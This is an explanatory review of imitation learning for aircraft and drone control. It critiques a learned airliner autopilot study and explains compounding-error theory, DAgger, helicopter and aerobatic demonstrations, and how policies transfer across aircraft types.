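| Altitude (ft) | 14,000 | 14,000.5 (0.4) | 14,000.9 (under 0.1) |
| Altitude (ft) | 32,000 | 32,000.7 (0.5) | 32,000.0 (under 0.1) |
| Climb rate (ft/min) | 500 | 499 (64) | 414 (190) |
| Climb rate (ft/min) | 1,500 | 1,503 (74) | 1,327 (59) |
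| Climb rate (ft/min) | 2,500 | 2,519 (113) | 2,347 (63) |
| Climb rate (ft/min) | −500 | −492 (57) | −486 (25) |
| Climb rate (ft/min) | −1,000 | −989 (66) | −1,188 (25) |
| Climb rate (ft/min) | −2,000 | −1,996 (78) | −1,887 (44) |
| Descent path, calm (°) | 3 | 3.02 (0.03) | 2.99 (0.01) |
| Descent path, 50-knot wind (°) | 3 | 3.03 (0.26) | 2.93 (0.14) |

The learned system also held speeds of 230, 320 and 350 knots to within 0.05 knots on average, much as the autopilot did. Holding 32,000 feet with an average error of less than a foot is very good flying, even in a simulator.

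The learned system varied more than the autopilot in nearly every test, which the averages hide. Baomar and Bentley judge it better than the autopilot on the approach in a 50-knot wind because its average was closer to 3 degrees. But errors above and below the path cancel in an average. Combining the average miss with the variation gives a typical error of about 0.27 degrees for the learned system and 0.16 for the autopilot, so the autopilot stayed closer to the path.

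The same calculation favours the learned system in five of the six climb-rate tests, and the autopilot only in the descent at 500 feet per minute. This is odd if the networks learned from that autopilot, since a copy should not easily beat the original. The autopilot, which came with the simulated aircraft, also looks poor for a mature product. It descended at nearly 1,200 feet per minute when the target was 1,000. Beating it is weak evidence of how the system would compare with the autopilot on a real 787.

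Baomar and Bentley acknowledge that altitude and climb rate oscillated when the trim network was in control. They suspect this happened because the network has to hold both an altitude and a climb rate, and they suggest splitting it in two, but they didn't test this. The trim network also had the largest training error of the 13 networks, at 0.01, so a poor fit to the data may have contributed.

### A test that gives the wrong verdict

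Baomar and Bentley used an equivalence test to decide whether the system's averages matched the autopilot's. An ordinary statistical test that finds no difference doesn't prove that two averages are the same. In this equivalence test, the averages count as equivalent only if the data show that the difference between them is greater than −0.8 and less than +0.8. Each limit is tested separately with a t statistic, which is the measured difference minus the limit, divided by the uncertainty in that difference. For equivalence, the t statistic must be above about 1.65 for the lower limit and below about −1.65 for the upper limit.

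When the target was a descent of 2,000 feet per minute, the two averages were 109.3 feet per minute apart, with an uncertainty of about 7.4. The statistics are:

lower end: (109.3 + 0.8) / 7.4 = 14.9

upper end: (109.3 − 0.8) / 7.4 = 14.7

Both are positive, so the upper half of the test fails by a wide margin. The paper still concludes that the averages are equivalent, probably because it took the probability for the upper end from the wrong side of the distribution. For the test at 500 feet per minute of descent, it gives a statistic of 0.82 a probability of 0.21, when the correct probability is 0.79. Because of this mistake, the paper misses a result in the system's favour: the system's average was 4 feet per minute from the target, and the autopilot's was 113.

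A bigger problem is that the margin is 0.8 for every measurement, whatever the unit. For climb rate, the margin is 0.8 feet per minute, so strict that almost nothing could pass. For the angle between the aircraft and the runway centreline, it is 0.8 degrees, but Baomar and Bentley count anything beyond 0.05 degrees as unsafe, so an aircraft well outside their safe zone could pass. The readings also come from moments close together on the same flights, so they are not independent, and the test's results look more certain than they are.

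None of this undoes the averages in the table, which are more informative than the verdicts.

### Landing in a 50-knot wind

For the landing tests, Baomar and Bentley set the wind to 50 knots with gusts to 70. An attempt succeeded if the aircraft stayed within 0.05 degrees of the runway centreline, which is 2.6 metres to either side over 3 kilometres.

| Conditions | Learned system | Its earlier version | Autopilot |
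|---|---|---|---|
| Crosswind at 90 degrees, strong turbulence, in the air | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 | Disconnected every time |
| Wind from 360 degrees, minor turbulence, in the air | 20 of 20 | No result | 5 of 20 |
| Wind from 360 degrees, minor turbulence, on the ground | 10 of 10 | No result | 2 of 10 |

The improvement over the earlier version is too large to put down to luck, and so is the gap between the learned system and the autopilot. But the autopilot was tested in easier weather. It kept disconnecting in the 90-degree crosswind, so the researchers changed the wind direction and reduced the turbulence until it would stay on. It succeeded 5 times out of 20 in those conditions. It could land in them, and its 15 failures were for straying outside a very narrow strip on the way down, not for crashing.

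Disconnecting in a 50-knot crosswind is also not obviously a fault. The JFK crew described earlier had a 23-knot limit for their automatic landing. Al Hashmi gives 38 knots as an example of a human pilot's limit and says the autopilot's is lower. He adds that the limit sometimes comes from how controllable the aircraft is, which a better autopilot can't change. Airlines don't land in crosswinds this strong, so the simulator's 787 may not behave like the real one in them.

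The success counts leave out much of what makes a crosswind landing hard. In a strong crosswind, an aircraft has to point partly into the wind to stay on the centreline, and the pilot has to straighten it just before touchdown so that the wheels don't hit the runway sideways. The counts don't cover this straightening or how hard the aircraft landed. All ten successes in the 90-degree crosswind cover only the flight before touchdown. The paper illustrates one landing in a 64-knot wind but gives no success rate for touchdown. Even ten successes in ten attempts are compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a failure rate of up to about one in four.

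It isn't clear what data trained the networks that handled the crosswind. Baomar and Bentley redesigned the roll, aileron and rudder networks to cope with extreme weather, but they describe no demonstration in a crosswind, and their only comparison with Al Hashmi's landing is in calm air. They write that a human pilot's data comes first "in most cases", so some networks may have learned from something else. The single flight was not enough if the researchers prepared extra data, but if the networks learned only from the calm landing, the result is a striking example of how error inputs can help a policy work in conditions far from its demonstrations.

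The claim that the system surpasses experienced pilots has even less support, because nobody landed by hand in the extreme weather. Baomar and Bentley asked Al Hashmi whether the system could land in crosswinds beyond the limits of autopilots and experienced pilots, and he said yes. He was not an independent judge, since he was the captain who flew the demonstration and had co-founded the company that supplied the training. He was still fairly restrained, rating the system's overall flying as that of an intermediate pilot, and he wanted more comparisons with other autopilots and more training on malfunctions.

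### Earlier versions and emergencies

The crash of Air France flight 447 prompted Baomar and Bentley's project, according to 2allmix's *Flight response* (2016), a blog's unattributed copy of a press article. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew held the nose up until the aircraft stalled and lost lift. Baomar said his system would keep the nose low enough to avoid a stall if it lost its speed readings. The article describes no test of this prediction.

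That version had ten networks, and Bentley thought a real aircraft would probably need hundreds. In a laboratory demonstration, it recovered from a loss of engine power, extreme turbulence and blinding hail. It had learned on a simulated Cirrus, a light aircraft, but it could also fly the simulator's airliners and fighter jets, which surprised the team. 2allmix gives no numbers for any of this, and the original article may not have either.

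A later version flew a simulated Boeing 777. In an interview for Flight Safety Australia's *Getting smart*, Baomar said it could complete whole flights and handle severe weather, an engine failure or fire, and an emergency landing or turnaround. The magazine gives no success rates either. It describes the system as mimicking skilled human pilots, but according to the 2021 paper, the earlier versions learned from Baomar, who had no piloting experience.

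The earlier system picked up some odd habits from his demonstrations. It used the throttle to hold altitude, imprecisely, couldn't hold a chosen speed or climb rate, and set the flaps incorrectly. It could handle winds of up to 50 knots if the wind direction shifted by no more than about 22 degrees. Baomar and Bentley brought in an airline captain to correct the flying habits and redesigned the networks at the same time, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the better pilot.

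The 2021 tests used only a simulated 787 and did not cover emergencies. The system still includes networks for emergencies, but the paper refers readers to the earlier versions for those results. Baomar and Bentley also present automatic takeoff as something no standard autopilot could do, though regulators have since approved automatic takeoff for an airliner.

Baomar told Flight Safety Australia that he wanted to move on to a real drone. He would record a remote pilot flying the drone, train the system on those recordings and then let the system fly it. The 2021 paper appears to be the pair's latest on the system, and it reports no real flights. Al Hashmi suggested a full-motion simulator as the next step.

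## Why copied control drifts and how training corrects it

Most of Baomar and Bentley's networks take only an error as input, which helps them cope with situations missing from the demonstration. A policy that takes the full set of readings has less protection, because it has learned what to do in the situations that pilots recorded, and its own mistakes can carry the aircraft outside them.

Suppose the recorded pilots all stayed within 10 feet of the correct descent path. The policy flies the same approach but holds the nose slightly too low, and after a few seconds the aircraft is 12 feet below the path. Any of the pilots could have corrected this easily, but they never had to, so the log has no examples of the correction. The policy still outputs a stick position, because it is a formula that accepts any input, but nothing in training made that output right. If it is wrong, the aircraft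 sinks to 20 feet below the path, further from anything a pilot recorded, and the next output is likely to be worse.

A very good demonstrator can therefore be a poor teacher. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) trained a program to play Super Mario Bros. by copying an expert that always jumped well before it reached an obstacle. The copy often got stuck against obstacles because the demonstrations never included that position.

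### How bad it can get

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the harm can grow with the square of the length of the task. Ross and colleagues state the result like this:

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

Here π* is the pilot, π is the copy, and J is the expected total penalty for each over T decisions. Each decision carries a penalty between 0 and 1, which might be 1 whenever the aircraft is outside safe limits. The error rate ε is the average probability that the copy chooses a different action from the pilot in the situations that the pilot's own flying produces.

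A 60-second landing at ten decisions a second has T = 600, so its total cost is at most 600. If the copy differs from the pilot once in a thousand decisions, ε is 0.001 and the extra cost is at most 600² × 0.001 = 360.

The limit depends on T squared because the copy has T chances to make a mistake, and each mistake can spoil up to T decisions. In the worst case, all the errors fall at the start. A copy that gets the first decision wrong 60% of the time but otherwise matches the pilot has an average error rate of 0.001 over 600 decisions. If that first mistake ruins the whole landing, the expected extra cost is 0.6 × 600 = 360. If the same errors are spread evenly over the minute, the limit is about 180, because later mistakes can spoil less of the landing.

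A training method called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, has a bound that grows with T instead of T²:

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε + a constant

The new term u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the pilot flies from then on. With u = 1 and the constant left out, the landing's extra cost is at most 600 × 0.001 = 0.6.

The comparison with 360 makes DAgger look somewhat better than it is. Its ε measures how well a policy can match the pilot in the situations the learner itself gets into during training, so 0.001 is harder to achieve. The bound also assumes unlimited practice flights in each round of training, and a number of rounds that grows roughly with uT. The value of u depends on the phase of flight. In cruise a pilot can usually undo a wrong action within seconds, but a hard push on the stick just above the runway is irreversible. If one action can spoil the entire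 landing, u is 600 and the bound is again 360.

These bounds give the maximum extra cost, not the expected amount. A copy with an error rate of 0.001 may still land well every time if its errors are small or the aircraft tends to right itself. When ε is greater than 1 in 600, the first bound exceeds 600, which is already the maximum cost of any landing, so it provides no useful limit.

### When the square disappears

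Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, found that cloning can avoid the T² penalty without any extra flying. They changed the loss. Their policy outputs a probability for each possible action, and the loss for a row is log(1/p), where p is the probability it gave to the action the pilot took. A probability of 0.5 costs 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 costs 4.6. For a pilot who always does the same thing in the same situation, the copy's total score falls short of the pilot's by at most:

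8R × log(2|Π| / δ) / n

Here n is the number of demonstrations, |Π| is the number of candidate policies, δ is the chance that the bound fails, and R is the range of the total score. The length of the flight affects the bound only through R. If every decision earns up to one point, R equals T, and a flight twice as long needs twice as many demonstrations, compared with four times as many under the older analysis. If only the outcome of the landing is scored, the number of demonstrations needed doesn't depend on the length of the flight.

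The proof works with whole flights. Until the copy and the pilot first disagree, their flights are identical, so the chance of at least one disagreement is the same whichever of them is flying. An error rate measured on the pilot's flights therefore also applies to the copy's flights. Foster and colleagues also prove that, under their assumptions, no method can do better in every case, even one that consults the pilot during training.

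The 2024 theorem's assumptions fit a cockpit log badly. It requires one of the candidate policies to match the pilot exactly, which is impossible if the pilot was responding to a runway or a radio call that the log leaves out. It also requires the pilot to be consistent, and without that the quadratic dependence on flight length can return. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) studies learners that can't fully reproduce the expert, for instance because they observe less than the expert does, and concludes that they have to practise in the environment. This makes the case for DAgger in aviation stronger than the 2024 theorem suggests.

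### Sticks that can take any position

All these error rates are also hard to apply to a stick, because it can take any position between its limits and a copy will almost never match the pilot exactly. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that a learner can get arbitrarily close to the right action and still count as wrong every time. The error rate of 0.001 in the landing example makes sense only if the controls move in bands, as they did in the 1992 study. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) shows how to use such bands while limiting the rounding error, which Simchowitz and colleagues warn can compound.

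Their main result is more worrying than T². They construct control problems in which the copy's error in use is at least proportional to 1.05^T times the best achievable error on the recordings, up to a cap. At that rate the error doubles about every 14 decisions, or every 1.4 seconds at ten decisions a second. The systems are stable, meaning that a disturbance dies away quickly whether the controls are left alone or the expert is flying.

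Copying a steady pilot can upset a steady aircraft. Two aircraft might each have a pilot whose habits steady that aircraft but would unsettle the other. If the learner can't tell which aircraft the recordings came from, it can't be sure of copying the right habits. Leaving the controls alone would be safe, but it wouldn't copy either pilot. In a simulation of one such problem, doing nothing beat every learned policy over time.

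The result covers smooth policies that respond only to the present observation and have at most a fixed amount of randomness. But if the aircraft may be unstable, no method that learns from demonstrations alone can avoid exponential growth in error in the worst case. These worst cases are built to be hard, and ordinary tasks can be much easier. When Foster and colleagues cloned an expert controller for a simulated walking robot, whose controls are also continuous, the copy did no worse relative to the expert on longer walks than on shorter ones.

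One way around the result is action chunking, in which the policy outputs several actions at once and carries them out before using a new observation. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, tested the usual explanations on robot arms, mainly on 90 simulated tasks with 50 human demonstrations each. A person's action was easiest to predict from the observation ten steps earlier. A policy that chose one action at a time from an old observation did at least as well on those tasks as one that used chunks. This looks like the half-second problem again. Lazzati and colleagues also found that acting on older observations reduces compounding error. Relying on this near the ground would be rash, because an aircraft in the flare can't tolerate the delay that a robot arm usually can.

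*Behavior Cloning Under PD Control* (2026) treats the gain of the low-level controller, or inner loop, as one factor in how a copy's errors spread. Two aircraft with the same learned policy could therefore drift differently if engineers tuned their inner loops differently.

### Averages and false cues

Drift builds up over time, but a copied policy can also be wrong at its first decision. Suppose six of ten pilots avoid the storm cloud described earlier by banking 20 degrees left, and the other four by banking 20 degrees right. A policy that always banks 20 degrees left has a squared loss of 4 × 40² = 6,400. One that banks 4 degrees left, the average, has a loss of 6 × 16² + 4 × 24² = 3,840. Training minimizes this loss, so it produces the 4-degree bank, which no pilot chose and which leads into the cloud.

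A policy that outputs probabilities can keep the two turns separate. A diffusion policy, for instance, refines random numbers step by step into an action, so it can turn left on one flight and right on another. It still has to stick to one turn, because a policy that chooses again ten times a second could alternate between left and right. It isn't clear how often this matters. Lazzati and colleagues say that diffusion policies rarely show distinct alternatives in practice, and theirs didn't. Perhaps the people in the recordings mostly agreed, or perhaps the policies didn't learn the second option.

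The other fault is copying a cue that merely accompanies the action, as the *Aero-VPA* policy did with its own last command. In a hypothetical example, a decision tree trained on the 1992 logs could have made the same mistake with the fuel level, and nothing in ordinary training would have prevented it. Each row included the fuel level, and every flight followed the same plan. If the tanks always started equally full, the fuel level tracked elapsed time, and the tree could have begun the left turn at a certain fuel level without losing any accuracy on the recordings. With less fuel at takeoff, it would have turned too early.

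A policy that relies on a false cue can be corrected with data in which the cue doesn't always accompany the right action, and the policy's own bad flights are a good source of such data. More flights like those it was trained on don't help, because the cue still accompanies the right action in them. Removing the suspect input may not help either, since the second *Aero-VPA* policy picked up another false cue.

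### Flying, relabelling and retraining

DAgger collects such data on purpose. The pilot flies first, and the computer trains a policy on the recordings. The policy then flies while the pilot gives the action they would take in each situation. The computer adds these examples to all the earlier ones, trains a new policy on the whole set, and the cycle repeats. In the landing example, the second round would include the aircraft 12 feet below the path, paired with the pilot's correction. The pilot can also make some of the decisions in early rounds, to keep a poor first policy out of situations that a better one would never reach.

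Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on Super Tux Kart, a racing game, using a track that floats in space so that a bad driver falls off. The policy set the steering five times a second, using a weighted sum of the colours in a shrunken screen image. Each round added one lap, or about 1,000 rows of data. Ordinary cloning did not improve with more laps from the human driver, because the laps were too alike. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell after five rounds and never fell after 15. With an earlier method that also let the learner drive, it still fell about twice a lap after 20 rounds. In theory, the number of rounds needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of decisions, so 15 is encouragingly few.

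*Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, a 2026 paper, still describes DAgger as a standard remedy for compounding errors, and Goktas Sever and colleagues used a modified version for their aerobatic policy. Falling off a track in a game is harmless, but K. C. and Lee (2022), in *Constrained Imitation Learning for a Flapping Wing Unmanned Aerial Vehicle*, note that DAgger can take an aircraft into unsafe states unless a supervisor helps, and that it needs the expert throughout. For a crewed aircraft, most of the training therefore has to happen in a simulator.

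Labelling is also awkward for a human pilot, who has more than the kart driver's one control to label. Twenty rounds of a one-minute landing at ten decisions a second require 12,000 labels. The pilot could supply them by moving a disconnected stick while watching the policy fly, but might push harder or for longer than in real flying because the aircraft doesn't respond. The labels would also still lag by the pilot's reaction time.

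### Recoveries, noise and the Porto aerobatics

Recording recoveries in the initial training data takes less work. An instructor puts the aircraft low, fast or off the centreline, and the pilot then takes over and corrects it. Logging begins only when the pilot takes over, because a policy trained on the upset itself would learn to cause it. A method called DART gets a similar effect by adding noise to the expert's commands during recording, which pushes the aircraft off its path and makes the expert correct it.

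Some theory supports both. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that plain cloning keeps compounding error small if the demonstrations spread widely enough around the normal path and the expert's control steadies the aircraft. Adding a fixed amount of noise to the finished policy does not replace that spread, because their proof that error can grow exponentially also covers such policies.

If variety is useful, discarding bad flights loses some of that benefit. Freitas, Camacho and Silva (2023), at the University of Porto, measured this effect in *Performing Aerobatic Maneuver with Imitation Learning*. They asked 25 amateur volunteers, from first-timers to keen users of flight simulators, to fly three manoeuvres in a simulated Extra 300S, an aerobatic aeroplane. They collected 162 examples of the Immelmann, a half-loop upwards followed by a half-roll; 153 of the Split-S, a half-roll followed by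 a half-loop downwards; and 157 of the Half Cuban Eight, in which the aeroplane flies five-eighths of a loop, rolls upright on the way down and levels out.

Each example got an error score for faults such as a lopsided loop, a roll that went too far or a change of heading midway. For each manoeuvre, the team trained policies on all the examples and on the best 90%, 75% and 60%. The policies were LSTMs, a type of neural network that takes in a sequence, here the last 15 readings. They controlled only the elevator and ailerons, since the volunteers flew at full throttle and the manoeuvres needed no rudder. Each policy then flew its manoeuvre five times.

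| Manoeuvre | Examples behind the chosen policy | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Immelmann | Best 75% | Scores improved as the team dropped bad examples, then worsened at the best 60%, which left fewer than 100 |
| Split-S | Best 90% | Four of the five runs scored among the best quarter of the human examples |
| Half Cuban Eight | Best 75% | The best 60% gave better scores, but that policy started the manoeuvre only at close to 200 knots |

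The Half Cuban Eight shows a drawback of selection. The volunteers had been told that 140 knots was enough for the half-loop, and the aircraft's top speed is only 240. The policy trained on the best 60% flew the manoeuvre well but would begin it only in a narrow range of speeds. The error score didn't measure this, and Freitas and colleagues noticed it by watching the policy fly.

The paper acknowledges that five runs are too few for proper statistics. The same runs were used to pick the best of four policies, so that policy's scores are probably slightly inflated. The broader finding, that a policy copied from amateurs can fly as well as the better amateurs, fits the clean-up effect from 1992.

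Between manoeuvres in a sequence, the simulator's own autopilot flew the aircraft straight for ten seconds. This gave the aircraft time to regain speed and stopped errors in one manoeuvre from building up in the next. The aircraft still strayed from its heading during the Half Cuban Eight and the Split-S, and the networks couldn't correct this because their inputs didn't include the heading.

### Building stability into the policy

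Another approach is to limit which policies training may choose. Simchowitz and colleagues show that this can work if the aircraft and the policy together multiply any disturbance by a factor ρ < 1 at each decision. The copy's errors then add up to at most a fixed multiple of the error at a single decision, however long the flight. That multiple is proportional to 1/(1 − ρ), which is 10 when ρ = 0.9. It is difficult to ensure that the learned policy has this property when nobody knows exactly how the aircraft responds.

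K. C. and Lee require the network controlling a simulated flapping-wing aircraft, modelled on the Monarch butterfly, to output no correction when the aircraft is exactly where it should be. Ordinary training only makes that output small, and a small constant push is enough to start a drift. The condition needs no new demonstrations and no expert on call. By itself, it doesn't guarantee that the aircraft will return after a gust, because it fixes the network's output at only one point.

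In *From Data to Decisions*, a dissertation from Munich, Rani (2025) goes further with a simulated F-18 fighter. Her policy is a quadratic formula, made of the readings, their squares and their products, and she fits it by least squares. The formula is simple enough for a Lyapunov analysis, which means finding a quantity that behaves like stored energy and proving that it keeps falling while the aircraft is off its target, so the aircraft must settle. The proof applies to her equations for the aircraft, and a real F-18 will differ from them somewhat. She also tested the policy in simulated wind and with noisy sensors.

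In both studies the expert was a program that calculates good control actions, so its actions were consistent and didn't depend on a view out of the window. Neither study shows that the same constraints would stabilize a controller copied from a human pilot.

### The path the pilot meant to fly

All these methods copy what the pilot did with the controls. A Stanford University group led by Andrew Ng copied the flight path instead and used it to fly a real helicopter. The university describes the work in *Stanford's 'autonomous' helicopters teach themselves to fly* (2008).

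The researchers added instruments to an ordinary radio-controlled helicopter about four feet long. Helicopters are unstable, and Pieter Abbeel, one of Ng's students, compared flying one to balancing a long pole on the palm of the hand. Abbeel and his fellow student Adam Coates first tried to write out the path for each stunt by hand. This worked for simple flips and rolls but failed for the "tic toc", in which the helicopter points straight up and swings from side to side like an upside-down pendulum. Replaying an expert's stick movements wouldn't work either, because once a gust pushed the helicopter off its path, the recorded movements would no longer suit its position.

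So the researchers had Garett Oku, an expert radio-control pilot, and others fly whole airshow routines while they recorded every movement of the helicopter. Oku repeated each stunt several times, slightly differently each time, and the learning program used the repeats to work out the path he was aiming for. This is more promising than averaging the turns around a storm cloud, because Oku was attempting the same thing each time. What all his attempts have in common is probably intended, so a wobble that appears in only one is probably a mistake.

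In flight, accelerometers, gyroscopes and magnetometers on the Stanford helicopter measured its motion and direction, and either satellite positioning or cameras on the ground tracked its position. A computer on the ground compared these measurements with the target trajectory, which came from the demonstrations, and radioed new commands 20 times a second. If a gust pushed the helicopter off the path, the next commands could steer it back, even if Oku had never been in that position. This feedback is also why the helicopter could fly despite the result on unstable aircraft, which concerns policies learned from demonstrations alone.

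The helicopter flew a five-minute show on its own, with flips, rolls, loops with pirouettes, an inverted tail slide and the tic toc. Eric Feron, who had worked on autonomous helicopters at MIT, called its range of manoeuvres by far the largest in the field. According to Stanford's account, the helicopter flew the routine better and more consistently than Oku, but the account gives no measurements, wind speeds or count of failed attempts.

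## Flying an aircraft type that was not in the training data

A different helicopter could in principle follow the path that Garett Oku meant to fly, but his stick movements would be wrong for it, even in still air, because the same movement does different things in different aircraft. A policy that has learned only the movements is therefore specific to the aircraft on which they were recorded.

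### One degree of elevator in two aircraft

At the moment the elevator moves, the pitch acceleration is:

a = q × S × c × C × δ / I

Here q is the dynamic pressure, the push of the oncoming air, which grows with the square of the airspeed. S is the wing area, and c is the chord, the average distance from the front of the wing to the back. C is the elevator effectiveness, which engineers measure or calculate for each type, and δ is the elevator's deflection. The product of these five terms is the turning force. I is the pitch inertia, which measures how hard it is to start the aircraft pitching.

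*Airplane Data*, a textbook appendix, has figures for a light aircraft like the Cessna 182 and an airliner like the Boeing 747-200. The 747's elevator effectiveness comes from another appendix, *Geometric, Mass, and Aerodynamic Characteristics of Selected Airplanes*. That value is for a somewhat faster and heavier 747, so the airliner's result is approximate.

| | Light aircraft, cruise | Light aircraft, approach | Airliner, approach |
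|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic pressure (lb/ft²) | 49.6 | 13.6 | 58.0 |
| Wing area (ft²) | 174 | 174 | 5,500 |
| Chord (ft) | 4.9 | 4.9 | 27.3 |
| Elevator effectiveness (per radian, sign left out) | 1.122 | 1.029 | 1.34 |
| Pitch inertia (slug ft²) | 1,346 | 1,346 | 30,500,000 |
| Pitch acceleration per degree of elevator (°/s²) | 35.3 | 8.9 | 0.38 |

For the light aircraft on approach, the calculation is 13.6 × 174 × 4.9 × 1.029 / 1,346 = 8.9. For the airliner, it is 58.0 × 5,500 × 27.3 × 1.34 / 30,500,000 = 0.38. The airliner's elevator produces nearly 1,000 times the turning force, but the airliner has more than 22,000 times the inertia, so one degree of elevator gives the light aircraft about 23 times the pitch acceleration. Speed also changes the elevator's effect within a single type, and the light aircraft's elevator is four times as powerful in cruise as on approach.

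The two aircraft differ much less once the nose has settled. An aircraft tends to return to its original angle to the oncoming air, and the nose stops moving when that tendency balances the effect of the elevator. According to the figures in the two appendices, one degree of elevator eventually changes this angle by about 1.7 degrees in the light aircraft on approach and 1.1 degrees in the airliner. A policy trained on the light aircraft would therefore use a roughly sensible amount of elevator in the airliner, but the response would come much later than in its training data. The policy might well pull further because the nose had hardly moved, and then overshoot.

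### A shared set of commands

One solution is for the policy to output only a target heading, altitude or speed, and for an inner loop built for the aircraft type to calculate the control movements. The policy's output would be the same in the light aircraft and the airliner, but to start the nose pitching at 1 degree per second per second, the inner loop would need about 0.11 degrees of elevator in the light aircraft and 2.6 degrees in the airliner.

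Sun and Tan (2026), in *BVR Sim*, tested this arrangement on simulated fighters that fire missiles at each other from beyond visual range. At each decision, their policy commands a change of up to 45 degrees in heading, 80 metres in altitude and 80 metres per second in speed, and chooses whether to fire. They trained it by reinforcement learning in an F-16, against an opponent that followed fixed rules. They then stopped the training and ran 960 one-on-one fights in each of five aircraft, once with an inner loop tuned to each type and once with the F-16's settings in every aircraft. The table gives the percentage of fights won by the policy and by a set of hand-written rules.

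| Aircraft | Policy with the type's own inner loop | Policy with the F-16's inner loop | Hand-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| F-16 (used in training) | 52.8 | 53.1 | 31.9 |
| F-15 | 47.4 | 24.9 | 3.8 |
| F/A-18 | 22.0 | 1.9 | 11.4 |
| F-22 | 80.1 | 0.0 | 44.3 |
| F-4N | 32.5 | 26.0 | 8.8 |

Across the four aircraft absent from training, the mean win rate was 45.50% with the right inner loops and 13.21% without them. The policy was identical in both cases, so the inner loops account for the difference. Only the overall win rates are available from this experiment, so it is unclear whether the F-22 went out of control with the F-16's settings or stayed in control but fought badly.

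A win rate also depends on the aircraft. The hand-written rules did best in the F-22 too, so the 80% win rate doesn't mean that the policy flew the F-22 better than the F-16 it had trained in.

Training on more types didn't remove the need for a matching inner loop. Sun and Tan trained another policy on all five fighters. Its mean win rate across the five was 55.3%, compared with 47.0% for the policy trained only on the F-16. But with the F-16's inner loop, the five-fighter policy won less than 1% of its fights in the F/A-18 and in the F-22.

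In *BVR Sim*, decisions about where to fly and when to shoot carried over between fighters, but someone who knew each fighter still had to supply the settings for its inner loop. Differences in performance also remain, because two aircraft may be given the same climb command when only one has the power to follow it. For an airliner, an inner loop that follows a requested heading, altitude and speed is already most of a conventional autopilot, so the policy would have little hand flying left to learn.

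### A description of the aircraft

A policy that moves the controls or sets the motors could receive a description of the aircraft as part of its input. In the elevator formula, q × S × c × C / I describes the aircraft with a single number, the pitch acceleration per unit of elevator deflection.

Konstantaropoulos, Rehberg and colleagues (2026) tried this on small drones with four or six rotors in *Embodiment-conditioned Generalist Control for Multirotor Aerial Robots*. They describe each drone to the policy with a grid that has a column for each rotor. The column shows how strongly that rotor's thrust pushes and turns the drone, adjusted for the drone's mass and inertia. The policy also receives each motor's response time and the thrust it produces at a given speed.

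Konstantaropoulos and colleagues trained the policy in a simulator, using reinforcement learning on 2,048 randomly generated designs at a time. The designs weighed between 20 grams and 2 kilograms, and many had tilted rotors or lopsided frames. The team discarded any that couldn't hover or turn quickly enough, including about 60% of the six-rotor designs. Training took five minutes on one graphics card.

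In the test, each policy flew a looping path in simulation with 1,024 designs, ten times per design. A design counted as a success if it finished without crashing, and straying more than four metres from the target counted as a crash.

| Policy | Six rotors | Four rotors |
|---|---|---|
| One policy for all designs, no description | 38% | 58% |
| One policy for all designs, with the description | 85% | 80% |
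| A separate policy trained for each design | 98% | 97% |

The format of the description mattered almost as much as having one. When the researchers supplied mass and inertia as separate numbers instead of working them into the grid, success with six rotors fell from 85% to 67%. The network had the same information but had to learn how the numbers combine. When the researchers replaced the grid with only the raw positions and angles of the rotors, success fell to 54%.

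An 85% success rate is far too low for carrying people, but the failures were concentrated in unusual designs. The policy succeeded with every design whose six rotors were all upright and in one plane. The designs it failed on also tended to have larger tracking errors under policies trained specifically for them.

The policy then flew three real six-rotor drones without further training: one flat, one with tilted rotors in a symmetrical layout, and one lopsided. Cameras in the room supplied each drone's position, and the average position errors were 13, 15 and 21 centimetres respectively. Although the drones differed in shape, they all weighed between 400 and 425 grams, so these flights hardly tested how the policy handles different weights.

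The method still requires measuring the aircraft. In simulation, the policy tolerated moderate errors in the stated mass but was more sensitive to errors in the rotors' positions and angles. Manufacturers have good data for an airliner, but the correct values change during a flight. The 747 in *Airplane Data* has 8% less pitch inertia on approach than in cruise, and the elevator's power varies with speed. The policy also works only for a fixed number of rotors, so the four-rotor and six-rotor drones needed separately trained networks.

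### Working out the aircraft from its responses

A policy doesn't need a description of the aircraft if it can estimate, while flying, how the aircraft responds. Suppose it moves the elevator by one degree and, a tenth of a second later, the nose is pitching at about 0.9 degrees per second. That fits the light aircraft on approach, whereas 0.04 degrees per second would fit the airliner. The policy needs memory for this because it has to compare a control movement with what happened afterwards.

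In *RAPTOR*, Eschmann, Albani and Loianno (2025) built a policy of this kind for quadrotors (drones with four rotors). They simulated 1,000 quadrotors and used reinforcement learning to train a separate policy for each. They then trained one small network to copy all 1,000 policies, which is imitation learning with programs rather than pilots as the teachers. The network doesn't receive the quadrotor's weight or power, so it can match the right teacher only by using its recent commands and the quadrotor's recent motion.

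To check that the network had worked out something about the quadrotor, Eschmann and colleagues fitted a linear formula that predicts the thrust-to-weight ratio from the contents of the network's memory. On flights not used in the fit, the formula explained about 95% of the variation in that ratio. Its estimate quickly got into the right range and improved as the flight went on.

The finished policy flew ten real quadrotors that had not been among the 1,000. The lightest weighed 32 grams and the heaviest 2.4 kilograms with its load, and they had different motors, propellers and onboard software. On a figure-of-eight lasting 5.5 seconds, typical position errors were between 17 and 29 centimetres. On one model, the Crazyflie, the error was 19 centimetres, compared with 17 for a policy trained only for that model. The researchers also flew a quadrotor by hand at 4.5 metres per second and then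 switched the policy on, and the quadrotor recovered and hovered.

The policy performed worse outside the range of its training. None of the simulated quadrotors in training had a thrust of more than five times its weight. When the researchers tested the policy in another simulator on a quadrotor with a thrust of about 12 times its weight, it kept the aircraft under control but made substantial errors in height.

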